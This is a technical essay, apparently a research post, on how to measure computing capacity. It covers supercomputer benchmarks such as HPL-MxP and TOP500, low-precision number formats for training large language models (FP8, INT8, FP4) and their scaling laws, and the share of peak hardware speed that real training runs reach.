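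To see how the correction works, suppose a calculator has to solve 3*x* = 1 but stores the inverse of 3 as 0.33. Its first answer is 0.33. Multiplying this by 3 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 too low. Multiplying that error by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so the new answer is 0.3333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the stored inverse stays at 0.33. HPL-MxP uses a more robust method called GMRES, but it also relies on a quickly computed approximate inverse and precisely calculated errors. On Aurora, the GPUs factor the matrix in BF16, while the CPUs calculate the errors and apply the corrections in FP64, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026).

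The HPL-MxP score divides a nominal operation count by the total time, which includes factoring, correcting and any rescaling of the numbers to fit the shorter format. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, use the same count as for HPL, whichever formats the program uses, and note that the results are "not the traditional flop/s". The rules require a factorization with about ⅔*n*³ floating-point operations, so the nominal count is close to the number of low-precision operations that the machine performs. *HPL MxP*, a critical technical note on the benchmark, is therefore wrong to claim that the program does no floating-point operations.

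The corrections add very little arithmetic. For a system with *n* unknowns, one round takes about 4*n*² operations, and the rules allow at most 50 rounds. With ten million unknowns, 50 rounds would add 0.003% to the operation count. The corrections can take a larger share of the time, because each round reads the whole matrix and makes the processors wait for one another. An HPL-MxP score is therefore best read as a slightly low measure of achieved speed in the short format. Entering it in an FP64 column would be a mistake, even though the answer has FP64 accuracy.

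HPL-MxP's matrices also make its problem easier than HPL's. HPL reorders equations to avoid dividing by small numbers, but HPL-MxP's matrices don't need this, which saves communication between processors. When Dongarra and Luszczek left out the reordering on ordinary random matrices, the errors grew by two to five orders of magnitude, even in FP64. The designers also have to keep the problem from becoming too easy. An older version of the *Rules*, written when the benchmark was called HPL-AI, made each diagonal entry as large as all the other entries in its row combined. Dongarra and Luszczek advise against a similar scheme for official runs because it makes the solution predictable. With the milder scaling they describe, GMRES alone can need more than 700 rounds, so a program can't meet the 50-round limit without the factorization.

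*HPL MxP* notes that going from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the HPL-MxP score for the same problem at the same final accuracy. The older rules set no minimum precision. SAKURAONE, a Japanese machine, reached 34 PFLOP/s on HPL and 340 PFLOP/s on HPL-MxP "using FP8 precision", according to *SAKURAONE* (2025). The rules now require at least 16 bits, a change that *HPL MxP* attributes to the arrival of FP8 entries.

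TOP500's table doesn't give the number format used in each run, and at least one entry appears to date from before the change. For Japan's ABCI 3.0, it lists two scores, 2.368 and 1.216 EFLOP/s, without explanation. AIST (2025), the institute that runs the machine, gave only the higher score, as 2.363 EFLOP/s, in June 2025. The higher score is nearly twice the lower one, as expected if the first run used FP8 and a later one used 16 bits.

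### LineShine at many speeds

LineShine has no GPUs. Its processor, the LX2, has 304 cores that run at 1.55 GHz, each with vector and matrix units. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, describes two dies with four clusters each, with 38 of the 40 cores in each cluster working. The quoted FP64 peak is 60.3 trillion FLOP/s per processor, or 128 operations per core per cycle, four times as many as on the Xeons with 512-bit vector units. For the whole machine, the peak-rate formula gives 13,789,440 cores × 1.55e9 × 128 = 2.736e18 FLOP/s, which exactly matches TOP500's figure.

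| LineShine | Speed, EFLOP/s (EOP/s for INT8) | Multiple of FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 peak | 40.2 | 14.7 |
| FP16 peak | 11 | 4.0 |
| HPL-MxP, FP16 with corrections in FP64 | 7.92 | 2.9 |
| FP32 peak | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| FP64 peak | 2.736 | 1 |
| HPL, FP64 | 2.198 | 0.80 |
| HPCG, FP64 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

The highest figure is about 1,800 times the lowest. A newspaper could call any of them the speed of LineShine.

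The INT8 figures in Dongarra's report don't quite agree. He gives 1,920 trillion operations per second for a node and 40.2 EOP/s for the whole system, but 22,680 nodes at that speed would reach 43.5 EOP/s. The system figure is probably wrong, because if each core does 2,048 INT8 operations per cycle, the same as Intel's AMX, the clock rate gives 43.8 EOP/s. The 8% gap is small compared with the other uncertainties in a world total.

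The difference between INT8 and FP8 matters much more. Dongarra lists FP64, FP32, BF16, FP16 and INT8 among the LX2's formats, but not FP8. An FP8 total therefore includes LineShine at its FP16 rate of 10.9 EFLOP/s, a quarter of its INT8 rate. LineShine's peak equals that of about 41,000 H100s in FP64, 22,000 in INT8, 11,000 in FP16 or 5,500 in FP8. Lux, a new American machine with just over 4,000 AMD GPUs, peaks at 20 EFLOP/s in FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). It ranks only 14th on HPL but adds almost twice as much as LineShine to an FP8 total.

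### How rankings reverse

The June 2026 scores for seven machines, with their place on each list in brackets, show how much the order depends on the benchmark:

| System and main processors | HPL, PFLOP/s | HPL-MxP, PFLOP/s | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL | HPCG, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, LX2 CPUs | 2,198 (1) | 7,923 (4) | 3.6 | 22.0 (1) |
| El Capitan, AMD MI300A | 1,809 (2) | 16,700 (1) | 9.2 | 17.4 (2) |
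| Frontier, AMD MI250X | 1,353 (3) | 11,400 (3) | 8.4 | 14.1 (4) |
| Aurora, Intel GPU Max | 1,012 (4) | 11,600 (2) | 11.5 | 5.6 (6) |
| JUPITER Booster, Nvidia GH200 | 1,000 (5) | 7,922 (5) | 7.9 | not submitted |
| Fugaku, A64FX CPUs | 442 (9) | 2,000 (10) | 4.5 | 16.0 (3) |
| CHIE-4, Nvidia B200 | 135 (21) | 3,300 (7) | 24.4 | 3.8 (8) |

LineShine is more than twice as fast as JUPITER on HPL, but the two are practically tied on HPL-MxP. Fugaku has less than half of Aurora's HPL speed and nearly three times its HPCG speed. (For El Capitan, TOP500's own table gives a gain of 9.6 because it uses an older HPL score.)

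TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links the small gain from mixed precision to a "CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators". That isn't quite the reason. LineShine's cores do have matrix units, and other CPUs have a much larger gap between formats. The fourth-generation Xeon's BF16 peak is 32 times its FP64 peak. What holds LineShine back is that its designers made FP16 only four times as fast as FP64. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) argues that the gain should approach the ratio of the two peak rates, because HPL-MxP is limited by arithmetic. More exactly,

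$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{low-precision peak}}{\text{FP64 peak}} \times \frac{\text{fraction achieved on HPL-MxP}}{\text{fraction achieved on HPL}}$$

For LineShine, this is 4 × 0.72 / 0.80 = 3.6.

CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has a far larger ratio of 16-bit peak to FP64 peak. SoftBank (2025) reports that the machine has more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which would have a dense 16-bit peak of about 9 EFLOP/s. TOP500 lists an FP64 peak of 0.152 EFLOP/s, so the ratio is about 59. CHIE-4 reaches 89% of its FP64 peak on HPL but only about 37% of its 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP, so its HPL-MxP score is 24.4 times its HPL score. Faster matrix units are harder to keep supplied with data. If SoftBank used FP8 for the HPL-MxP run, a 16-bit run might give half the gain, about 12, which would be close to Aurora's. A large gain can also result from weak FP64 hardware, so it is a poor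 guide to a machine's absolute speed.

Pilz and colleagues compare two supercomputers with similar HPL scores but very different peak speeds in an AI number format. Eagle, a Microsoft system with H100s, scores 561 PFLOP/s on HPL, 1.27 times Fugaku's 442, but its 8-bit peak is nearly seven times Fugaku's. TOP500's core count for Eagle implies 14,400 H100s, which together peak at 28.5 EOP/s in INT8. Fugaku's 7.6 million cores run at 2.2 GHz and can each do 256 INT8 operations per cycle, as many as a third-generation Xeon core, for a total of 4.3 EOP/s. In FP8 the ratio doubles to about 13, because Fugaku would have to use FP16.

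No single factor converts an HPL score into 8-bit capacity, even for the two CPU-only machines. The INT8 peak is 8 times the FP64 peak on Fugaku and about 15 or 16 times on LineShine.

### The TOP500 total and what it leaves out

TOP500 adds up the HPL scores of all 500 machines on its list. The total rose from 14.99 EFLOP/s in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that it then rose only 4.4%, to 19.57, by November 2026. The top ten did not change, and only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The total measures achieved FP64 speed on one favorable task, so it isn't comparable with totals that add up peak rates.

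LineShine alone accounts for almost 60% of the increase between November 2025 and June 2026. TOP500 had not listed it before, although Dongarra says its hardware development began in 2023. The total grew when the operators submitted a score, which may not be when the capacity came into use. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the machines that "happened to submit" HPL results. The list probably misses more machines in China, which had 18 systems on it in November 2026, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

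The largest omission from the TOP500 list is commercial AI data centers. Even a small machine can qualify. KAIROS, a cluster in Toulouse, ranked 446th in June with 3.05 PFLOP/s, and its core count implies just 64 Nvidia GH200 chips. Many companies own far more chips but don't submit results. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500's statement that five American companies owned an estimated 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle is a rare entry from this group.

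Eagle achieves about 39 trillion FLOP/s per H100 on HPL. At that rate, roughly 500,000 H100s would match the whole November list. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips amount to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times as many. But the comparison works only for actual H100s, because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed. A data center with 10,000 B300s would have a native FP64 peak of 14 PFLOP/s, too little for the top 100 even if it achieved all of it. In FP8, the same chips would peak at 50 EFLOP/s, more than four times LineShine's capacity.

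The list also overlaps with counts of AI chips. Of the 500 machines in November, 291 contain accelerators, and some of their chips, such as Eagle's H100s, also appear in totals of AI hardware. Adding the TOP500 total to such a figure would count them twice. An estimate of capacity outside AI accelerators would count only the machines that run on CPUs alone. The two largest of these on the list are LineShine and Fugaku, which together provide 2.64 of the 19.57 EFLOP/s on HPL. In an FP8 total, where both would have to use FP16, their combined peak is about 13 EFLOP/s, equal to that of 6,600 H100s.

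## Which number formats can train a large model

A world total in 8-bit or 4-bit operations matters for AI training only if models can be trained in those formats. Developers have trained in 16 bits for years and increasingly use FP8. Nvidia has published good results for FP4, but on models far smaller than frontier models, and the public evidence for INT8 is older and more limited. In every case, training still does some of the calculations in longer formats.

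### One training step in mixed precision

In mixed-precision training, software uses a short format for the large matrix multiplications and a longer one for numbers that rounding would damage. Most of the multiplications take place in the model's linear layers, which multiply the incoming numbers (activations) by a matrix of parameters, also called weights. One training step goes roughly like this:

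1. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a short-format copy from it, with scale factors.
2. In the forward pass, each linear layer multiplies activations by the short weights. The matrix units read short numbers but usually add the products in FP32.
3. In the backward pass, each linear layer's two multiplications also take short numbers as inputs. Their results are gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if an activation or a weight changed slightly.
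4. The software adds up the weight gradients from all the chips in FP32.
5. The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into updates, changes the FP32 master weights. It also stores running averages of past gradients in FP32.

The three multiplications in steps 2 and 3 make up the 6 FLOP per parameter per token in the usual estimate of training compute, so a faster short format speeds up most of the arithmetic. Methods differ in exactly which parts they keep in longer formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Abecassis, Agrusa and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's method for training in FP4, which follows these steps but leaves attention, normalization, the lookup table for words and the output layer in BF16 or FP32.

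Master weights need more precision because updates are small. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008. If a weight is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1. After a thousand such updates the weight should be 2, but in BF16 it is still 1. FP32 is precise enough to register each update.

For gradients, a number format's range matters more than its precision. Many gradients are tiny, and their sizes differ by orders of magnitude. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6e-8, so gradients much smaller than that become zero and the corresponding weights stop changing. Developers who train in FP16 avoid this by multiplying the model's error by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, and the software divides the gradients by 1,024 before updating the weights. BF16 can represent numbers down to about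 1e-38, so it doesn't normally need this scaling. Its lower precision does little harm because each gradient is already a rough estimate from a small sample of the training data.

Rounding errors in gradients become harmful if they are all in the same direction. Rounding to the nearest value in FP4 always turns a gradient of 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which gives 0.1 on average. Abecassis and colleagues found that their largest model needed stochastic rounding of gradients to train properly. When they applied it to weights or activations in a smaller model, training diverged, meaning the error grew instead of shrinking. This is probably because stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors than rounding to the nearest value.

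### From FP32 to FP8

Training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s, according to Pilz and colleagues. Nvidia's hardware supported FP16 first, and BF16 later made scaling the error unnecessary. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of frontier training in BF16. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8, and in September 2025 Abecassis and colleagues described FP8 training as widely adopted.

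Their own FP8 reference model has 62 blocks of layers. All linear layers use the finer FP8 variant (E4M3), except those in the first block and the last two, which stay in BF16. Gradients also use E4M3, although the designers of FP8 intended the wider-range variant for them. E4M3 has enough range here because each group of 128 gradients has its own scale factor.

Training in FP8 instead of BF16 makes a model only slightly less accurate. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained 375 versions of language models with 280 to 910 million parameters, using combinations of BF16, FP8 and FP4. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. For a model with 430 million parameters, their fitted constants imply that FP8 raises the loss by about 0.15% over BF16.

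Outsiders mostly have to guess which format was used to train the largest models of 2025 and 2026. Pilz and colleagues note that developers usually don't report it, which makes it hard to say when 8-bit training became common. xAI does not appear to have disclosed the format for Grok 4, the source of the reference run, but its Colossus cluster used H100s and H200s, which have no FP4 circuits. If xAI trained Grok 4 there, it most likely used BF16, FP8 or both. The format is much harder to infer for newer runs on Blackwell chips, which also support FP4.

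### The weaker case for INT8

INT8 matters for a world total because many processors outside AI accelerators have fast INT8 arithmetic but no FP8. INT8 is difficult to train with because its range is narrow. Its largest value is 127 times its smallest positive one, compared with about 229,000 times for the finer FP8 variant, so a single very large activation is more likely to make the rest of its group round to zero. Smaller groups, each with its own scale factor, reduce this problem.

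In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) credit two INT8 methods, among others, with making 8-bit training practical. SwitchBack (2023) was developed during work on models that combine images and text. Jetfire (2024) keeps data in INT8 as it moves between operations and uses one scale factor per block. Neither is evidence that INT8 works for a training run near frontier size.

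Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence on how integer formats compare with floating point. They fitted a formula to small models trained with integer formats, then trained larger models, up to about 1.6 billion parameters, in floating point. The floating-point models did slightly better than the formula predicted, and the difference became clear only at 4 bits. This is encouraging for INT8, but the integer experiments simulated short formats on H100s and rounded only the forward pass, so they didn't test INT8 gradients, where range matters most.

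An INT8 peak is therefore best treated as an upper limit on training capacity. The 16-bit rate is a safer estimate. It is half the INT8 peak for a fourth-generation Xeon or Fugaku, and about a quarter for LineShine.

### Training in FP4

FP4 has only eight magnitudes, so its scale factors matter even more. Two versions are in use, MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scale factor that must be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, dividing it by a factor of 0.5 would give 6.2, which exceeds FP4's maximum of 6. The software therefore usually picks a factor of 1, so the number rounds to 3 and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale factor, which can be much closer to the ideal factor, plus an FP32 factor for the whole matrix.

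Abecassis and colleagues combined NVFP4 with four measures:

- They kept about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the network.
- They used stochastic rounding for gradients.
- They gave each 16 × 16 square of weights one scale factor, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
- For the weight gradients, they first mixed the inputs in groups of 16 by adding and subtracting them (a Hadamard transform). This spreads one very large number over the whole group, and because both inputs get the same mixing, it cancels out in the product.

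Removing any of these made training worse.

Abecassis and colleagues tested the method on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, using the FP8 model above as the baseline. By the usual rule, that is 7.2e23 FLOP, about a 700th of the reference run. The FP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run and rose to slightly more than 1.5% above it near the end, when the optimizer's steps shrink. Test scores barely differed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The FP4 model was slightly better on mathematics and about three points worse on coding, a gap they suspect is noise.

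Agrusa and colleagues improved on this recipe, mainly with a better way of keeping gradients unbiased. They trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, with the last 15% of layers in BF16, and compared them with BF16 versions:

| Model | Approximate training compute | Loss above BF16 | Improvement over the 2025 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 4.8e22 FLOP | under 1.2% | 0.24 percentage points |
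| Mixture of experts, 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active | 1.9e22 FLOP | under 0.81% | 0.36 percentage points |

Repeated runs of the older recipe differed by at most 0.06%, so chance is unlikely to explain either the gaps or the improvements. The benchmark results are less informative here because the published table compares the two FP4 recipes with each other, not with BF16.

The BF16 layers were essential. When Agrusa and colleagues ran every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Abecassis and colleagues had also found that their models diverged without some layers in higher precision. Yet a close variant of the newer recipe had worked on small models with all layers in FP4. The ranking of recipes also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A short FP4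 test is therefore not a reliable guide to a frontier run.

### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict the loss of larger ones. Kumar and colleagues added precision to a standard law:

$$L = A\,[N f(P)]^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E, \qquad f(P) \approx \left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)^3$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $P$ the number of bits. The other letters are fitted constants, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. In this formula, a model trained at $P$ bits behaves like a smaller model with $N f(P)$ parameters. The three factors in $f(P)$ stand for weights, activations and attention.

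Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to $N \times D \times P$, so halving the number of bits, $P$, halves the compute. The effective number of parameters is $M = N f(P)$. For a fixed compute budget, $M \times D$ is proportional to $f(P)/P$, and the best precision maximizes this ratio. The ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs.

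Their fitted constants, which differ for weights, activations and attention, give these values:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters, f(P) | Effective parameters per unit of cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 |

This is why Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. The second column can also be read as the value of an operation relative to one at full precision. By this law, an 8-bit operation is worth about 83% as much to the model, and a 4-bit operation only 19%. Even at four times the speed of 16-bit training, 4-bit training would improve the model less in the same time.

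Developers who fix a model's size in advance, for example to keep it cheap to run, are an exception. They can use extra compute only for more tokens or more bits, and the best precision then rises slowly with the compute budget.

The constants come from models of 30 to 220 million parameters and one simple way of rounding, and Kumar and colleagues warn against applying them to other settings. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula's predictions differed considerably from the results of low-precision floating-point training. It also found that beyond a certain amount of data, more tokens can make a low-precision model worse. This limit is higher for larger models, formats with more bits and smaller blocks.

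The 4-bit penalty also depends a great deal on the training method. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law to its own method for short formats and found that 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than anything longer. Under Kumar's assumption about compute, 4 bits beats 8 if $f(4)$ is only more than half of $f(8)$.

Kim and colleagues make a different objection, that some of the damage from short numbers may be permanent. In the earlier laws, a developer can always make up for it with more parameters or more data. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0.25 and the short format has only whole numbers, so the best available choice is 0. The master weight starts at 0.5, which rounds to 1. That is too high, so the optimizer lowers the master weight, which then rounds to 0. That is too low, so three smaller updates raise it back to 0.5. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1,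 0, 0, 0 for as long as training goes on.

Their law therefore keeps the effective number of parameters but adds two permanent errors, one for each pass:

$$L = \left(A\,[\rho_N N]^{-\alpha} + B\,[\rho_D D]^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma} + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b + E$$

The fitted law estimates that about 92% of parameters are effective with NVFP4 and that the data lose none of their value. Permanent errors total about 0.023 with the best rounding method, compared with less than 0.003 for FP8. When predicting the loss of runs left out of the fit, the law reduced squared error by a factor of 1.6 to 11 compared with an earlier law.

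When low precision causes permanent errors, the best format depends on the compute budget. As a run grows, the part of the loss that compute can remove shrinks, so the permanent part makes up more of the remainder. If FP4 ran three times as fast as BF16 and FP8 ran 1.8 times as fast, then under the law FP8 would be better than FP4 for the forward pass from about 1e20 FLOP and for both passes from about 5e22 FLOP. The backward pass can stay in FP4 up to a larger budget because it does two thirds of the arithmetic and is less affected by rounding.

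### What an FP4 operation is worth

A loss gap means little until it is converted into compute. The simplest way is to assume that loss falls as a power of compute, $L = k\,C^{-a}$. If FP4 raises the loss by a fraction $g$, the developer has to multiply the compute by

$$m = (1+g)^{1/a}$$

to get back to the original loss. With $a = 0.05$, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. The 0.81% gap of the mixture-of-experts model then costs $1.0081^{20} = 1.175$, or about 17% more compute, and each FP4 operation is worth about 0.85 of a BF16 operation.

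The value 0.05 is an assumption, but one of Nvidia's experiments allows a rough check. Abecassis and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in both FP4 formats. The final loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16's with MXFP4 and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. A loss difference of about 1% therefore corresponded to a factor of 1.36 in compute, which gives $a = 0.032$. This may be slightly too low, because the experiment added only tokens, and a developer could also have enlarged the model.

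| Exponent a | Extra compute for a 0.81% gap | For a 1.2% gap | For a 1.5% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (assumed) | 17% | 27% | 35% |
| 0.032 (from the MXFP4 test) | 29% | 45% | 59% |
| 0.02 (closer to the floor) | 50% | 82% | 111% |

Nvidia rates the peak speed of FP4 at four times that of BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. It rates the peak speed of FP8 at twice that of BF16 on both. Abecassis and colleagues did not report running times. Kim and colleagues treated the FP4 speed-up as an unknown, and for FP8 they used a speed-up of 1.8, which Nvidia had reported for matrix multiplications alone.

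Keeping some layers in BF16 greatly reduces the rated gain from FP4. If 15% of the linear-layer work stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, as on the GB200, the total takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.8. On the GB300 the speed-up is 3.4. Dividing by 1.29 to account for the 29% of extra compute lowers these to 2.1 and 2.7. FP4 therefore clearly beats BF16, but on the GB200 it barely beats FP8, which has a rated speed-up of 2 and almost no loss gap. If FP4's loss gap were 1.2%, it would be slightly behind FP8 on the GB200. Including attention and other work outside the linear layers would bring all of these speed-ups closer to 1.

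A developer can also avoid most of the gap by changing formats partway through training. When Abecassis and colleagues switched the 12-billion-parameter model from FP4 to BF16 for the last 18% of training, its loss matched that of the FP8 model, so the FP4 operations in the first 82% contributed as much to training as FP8 ones would have. But the switch slows training. At rated speeds on a GB200, the linear layers would run about 2.1 times as fast as in BF16 over the whole run, which is close to their speed in FP8. Switching only the forward pass puts just 6% or so of all computation in BF16 and reduces the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

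For a run as large as the reference run, the answer depends almost entirely on which scaling law is used. Under Kim's law, more compute could lower the BF16 loss at that size by only about another 0.01. That is less than the permanent error of FP4, so no FP4 run of any size could match the BF16 run. But the same calculation implies that even FP8 would need more than twice the compute of BF16, which is hard to reconcile with how widely developers use FP8. The largest run behind the law used 1.6e20 FLOP, three million times less than the reference run. The law also seems too pessimistic for runs much smaller than the reference run. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, it predicts that extra tokens help only about a quarter as much as they did in the MXFP4 test, though the two used different data.

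For models of the size tested so far, I'd count an FP4 operation as roughly 0.7 to 0.85 of a BF16 operation, and only in the linear layers that can run in FP4. Multiplying a chip's FP4 peak by its full training time overestimates compute because it values each operation too highly and, which is the larger error, assumes that the whole model can use FP4.

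## The share of peak speed reached in AI training

A peak rate turns into training compute only after the estimator multiplies it by the share of the peak that a real run reaches. The usual measure of this share is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{model FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak rate of one chip in format } f}$$

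Model FLOP are the operations that training mathematically requires. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows PaLM in counting $6N + 12LHQT$ model FLOP per token. The first term is the usual 6 FLOP for each of the model's $N$ parameters. The second term adds attention, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) per layer, $Q$ the size of a head and $T$ the sequence length. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gets 57.9 billion FLOP per token, and attention makes up 22% of that.

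### Repeated work

The backward pass uses activations from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory. To save memory, a developer can discard most of them and recompute them during the backward pass. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all 8, while MFU counts only 6 because the repeated work doesn't train the model any further.

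*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives step times for a model with a trillion parameters on 512 A100s, with full recomputation and with a method that recomputes only a small part. It states the utilization only for the second method, but the step times are enough to work out the first:

| | Full recomputation | Mostly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 94.4 s | 71.5 s |
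| HFU | about 57% | 57.0% |
| MFU | about 43% | 56.3% |

The chips were equally busy in both cases, but with full recomputation they spent a quarter of their operations on repeats.

PaLM reached an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). Only repeated work can separate the two measures, because waiting for data adds no operations and so lowers both in the same proportion. *MLSYSIM* is therefore wrong to attribute part of the gap to communication between chips. Using PaLM's HFU in place of its MFU would overstate the training compute by a quarter.

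### Losses inside the chip

Even a large matrix multiplication on one chip falls short of the chip's peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, cites an engineering handbook's figure of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s for the best achievable matrix speed of an H100, or 80% of its BF16 peak.

Chips fall short of their peak rate partly because that rate assumes a fixed clock speed, while real chips slow their clocks when they reach a power or temperature limit. DeepSeek's engineers combined computation, memory access and communication in one program to keep every part of the chip working, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names power throttling as a key limit on such programs. Heat alone seems to have little effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of higher midday temperatures.

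Memory speed is another reason training falls short of peak. The accelerators in CNIS, a Chinese supercomputer, peak at 470 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and can read 1.8 trillion bytes a second, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). To stay at peak, they must do at least 261 operations for every byte they move. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in FP16 takes 2*n*³ operations and moves at least 6*n*² bytes, so it does at most *n*/3 operations per byte. Matrices narrower than about 780 are therefore too small to reach the peak, however good the software is. Adding two lists of FP16 numbers moves 6 bytes for each addition, which limits the accelerator to 0.06% of its peak. Simple steps like this add time to a training run but almost nothing to its FLOP count.

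### Communication and idle stages

No large model fits on one chip, so the chips have to exchange parameters, activations and gradients. If they do this while computing, the exchange adds little time. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that in the mixture-of-experts layers of their V4-Pro model, one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of computation is enough for the exchange to add no time.

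This rule shows why a faster format can lower utilization. A GB300 running at its dense FP8 peak of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would need 814 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Its links to the other chips in its rack provide 900, and its network connection to other racks provides only 100. Unless the messages also became shorter, running at the FP4 peak of 15,000 trillion FLOP/s would require about 2,400 gigabytes per second, more than either connection can carry.

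In practice, communication is often only partly hidden. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites two measurements in which communication took 32% and 34% of the time spent training mixture-of-experts models. Communication can also use circuits that would otherwise do arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks for communication when it trained V3.

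The software strongly affects how much of this loss remains. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Nvidia that requests each block of parameters just before the multiplication that needs it. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it ran 1.25 times as fast as an older Nvidia method on 256 GB300s and 1.55 times as fast on 1,024. The older method lost about a fifth of its speed per chip between those two sizes, while the new one lost 2%. Whether a utilization measured on a few hundred chips holds for a larger cluster can therefore depend on the software.

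Pipelining causes a different kind of waiting. A developer can give each group of chips a few of the model's layers and pass small batches of data from one group to the next. At the start of each step, the last group waits for the first batch to arrive. The backward pass runs in the opposite direction, from the last group to the first, so at the end of the step the last group is idle while the earlier ones finish. Meta gives the ratio of idle time to working time as

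$$\frac{p-1}{v \times m}$$

where $p$ is the number of groups, $m$ the number of small batches and $v$ the number of separate blocks of layers in each group. With 16 groups, 16 batches and one block per group, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips are idle almost half the time. Dividing each group's layers into eight blocks lowers the idle share to about 10%. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar loss, with 2.06 idle seconds in a step of 19.93 seconds.

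### Failures and restarts

MFU is usually measured while a run is going well. In a large run, thousands of chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop them all. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, mostly because software handled nearly all the restarts. Meta's earlier training run for OPT-175B, on 992 A100s, lost 56% of its total time to failures, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

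*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the American company Reflection, gives the most detailed recent account. Reflection trained a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, and the steps that went into the finished model took 77% of that time. The share rises to 83% if we exclude the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. After a set of repairs, it reached 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

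The run restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first training step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed. Because of these recoveries, the average MFU was 18%, compared with 21% in steady operation. Multiplying 18% by the 77% of time that was productive gives an overall utilization of about 14%. Estimating from the model's size gives a similar result. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the usual rule gives 3.3e24 FLOP, or 287 trillion FLOP per second for each chip over the 21.9 days, which is 13% of the peak rate Reflection uses.

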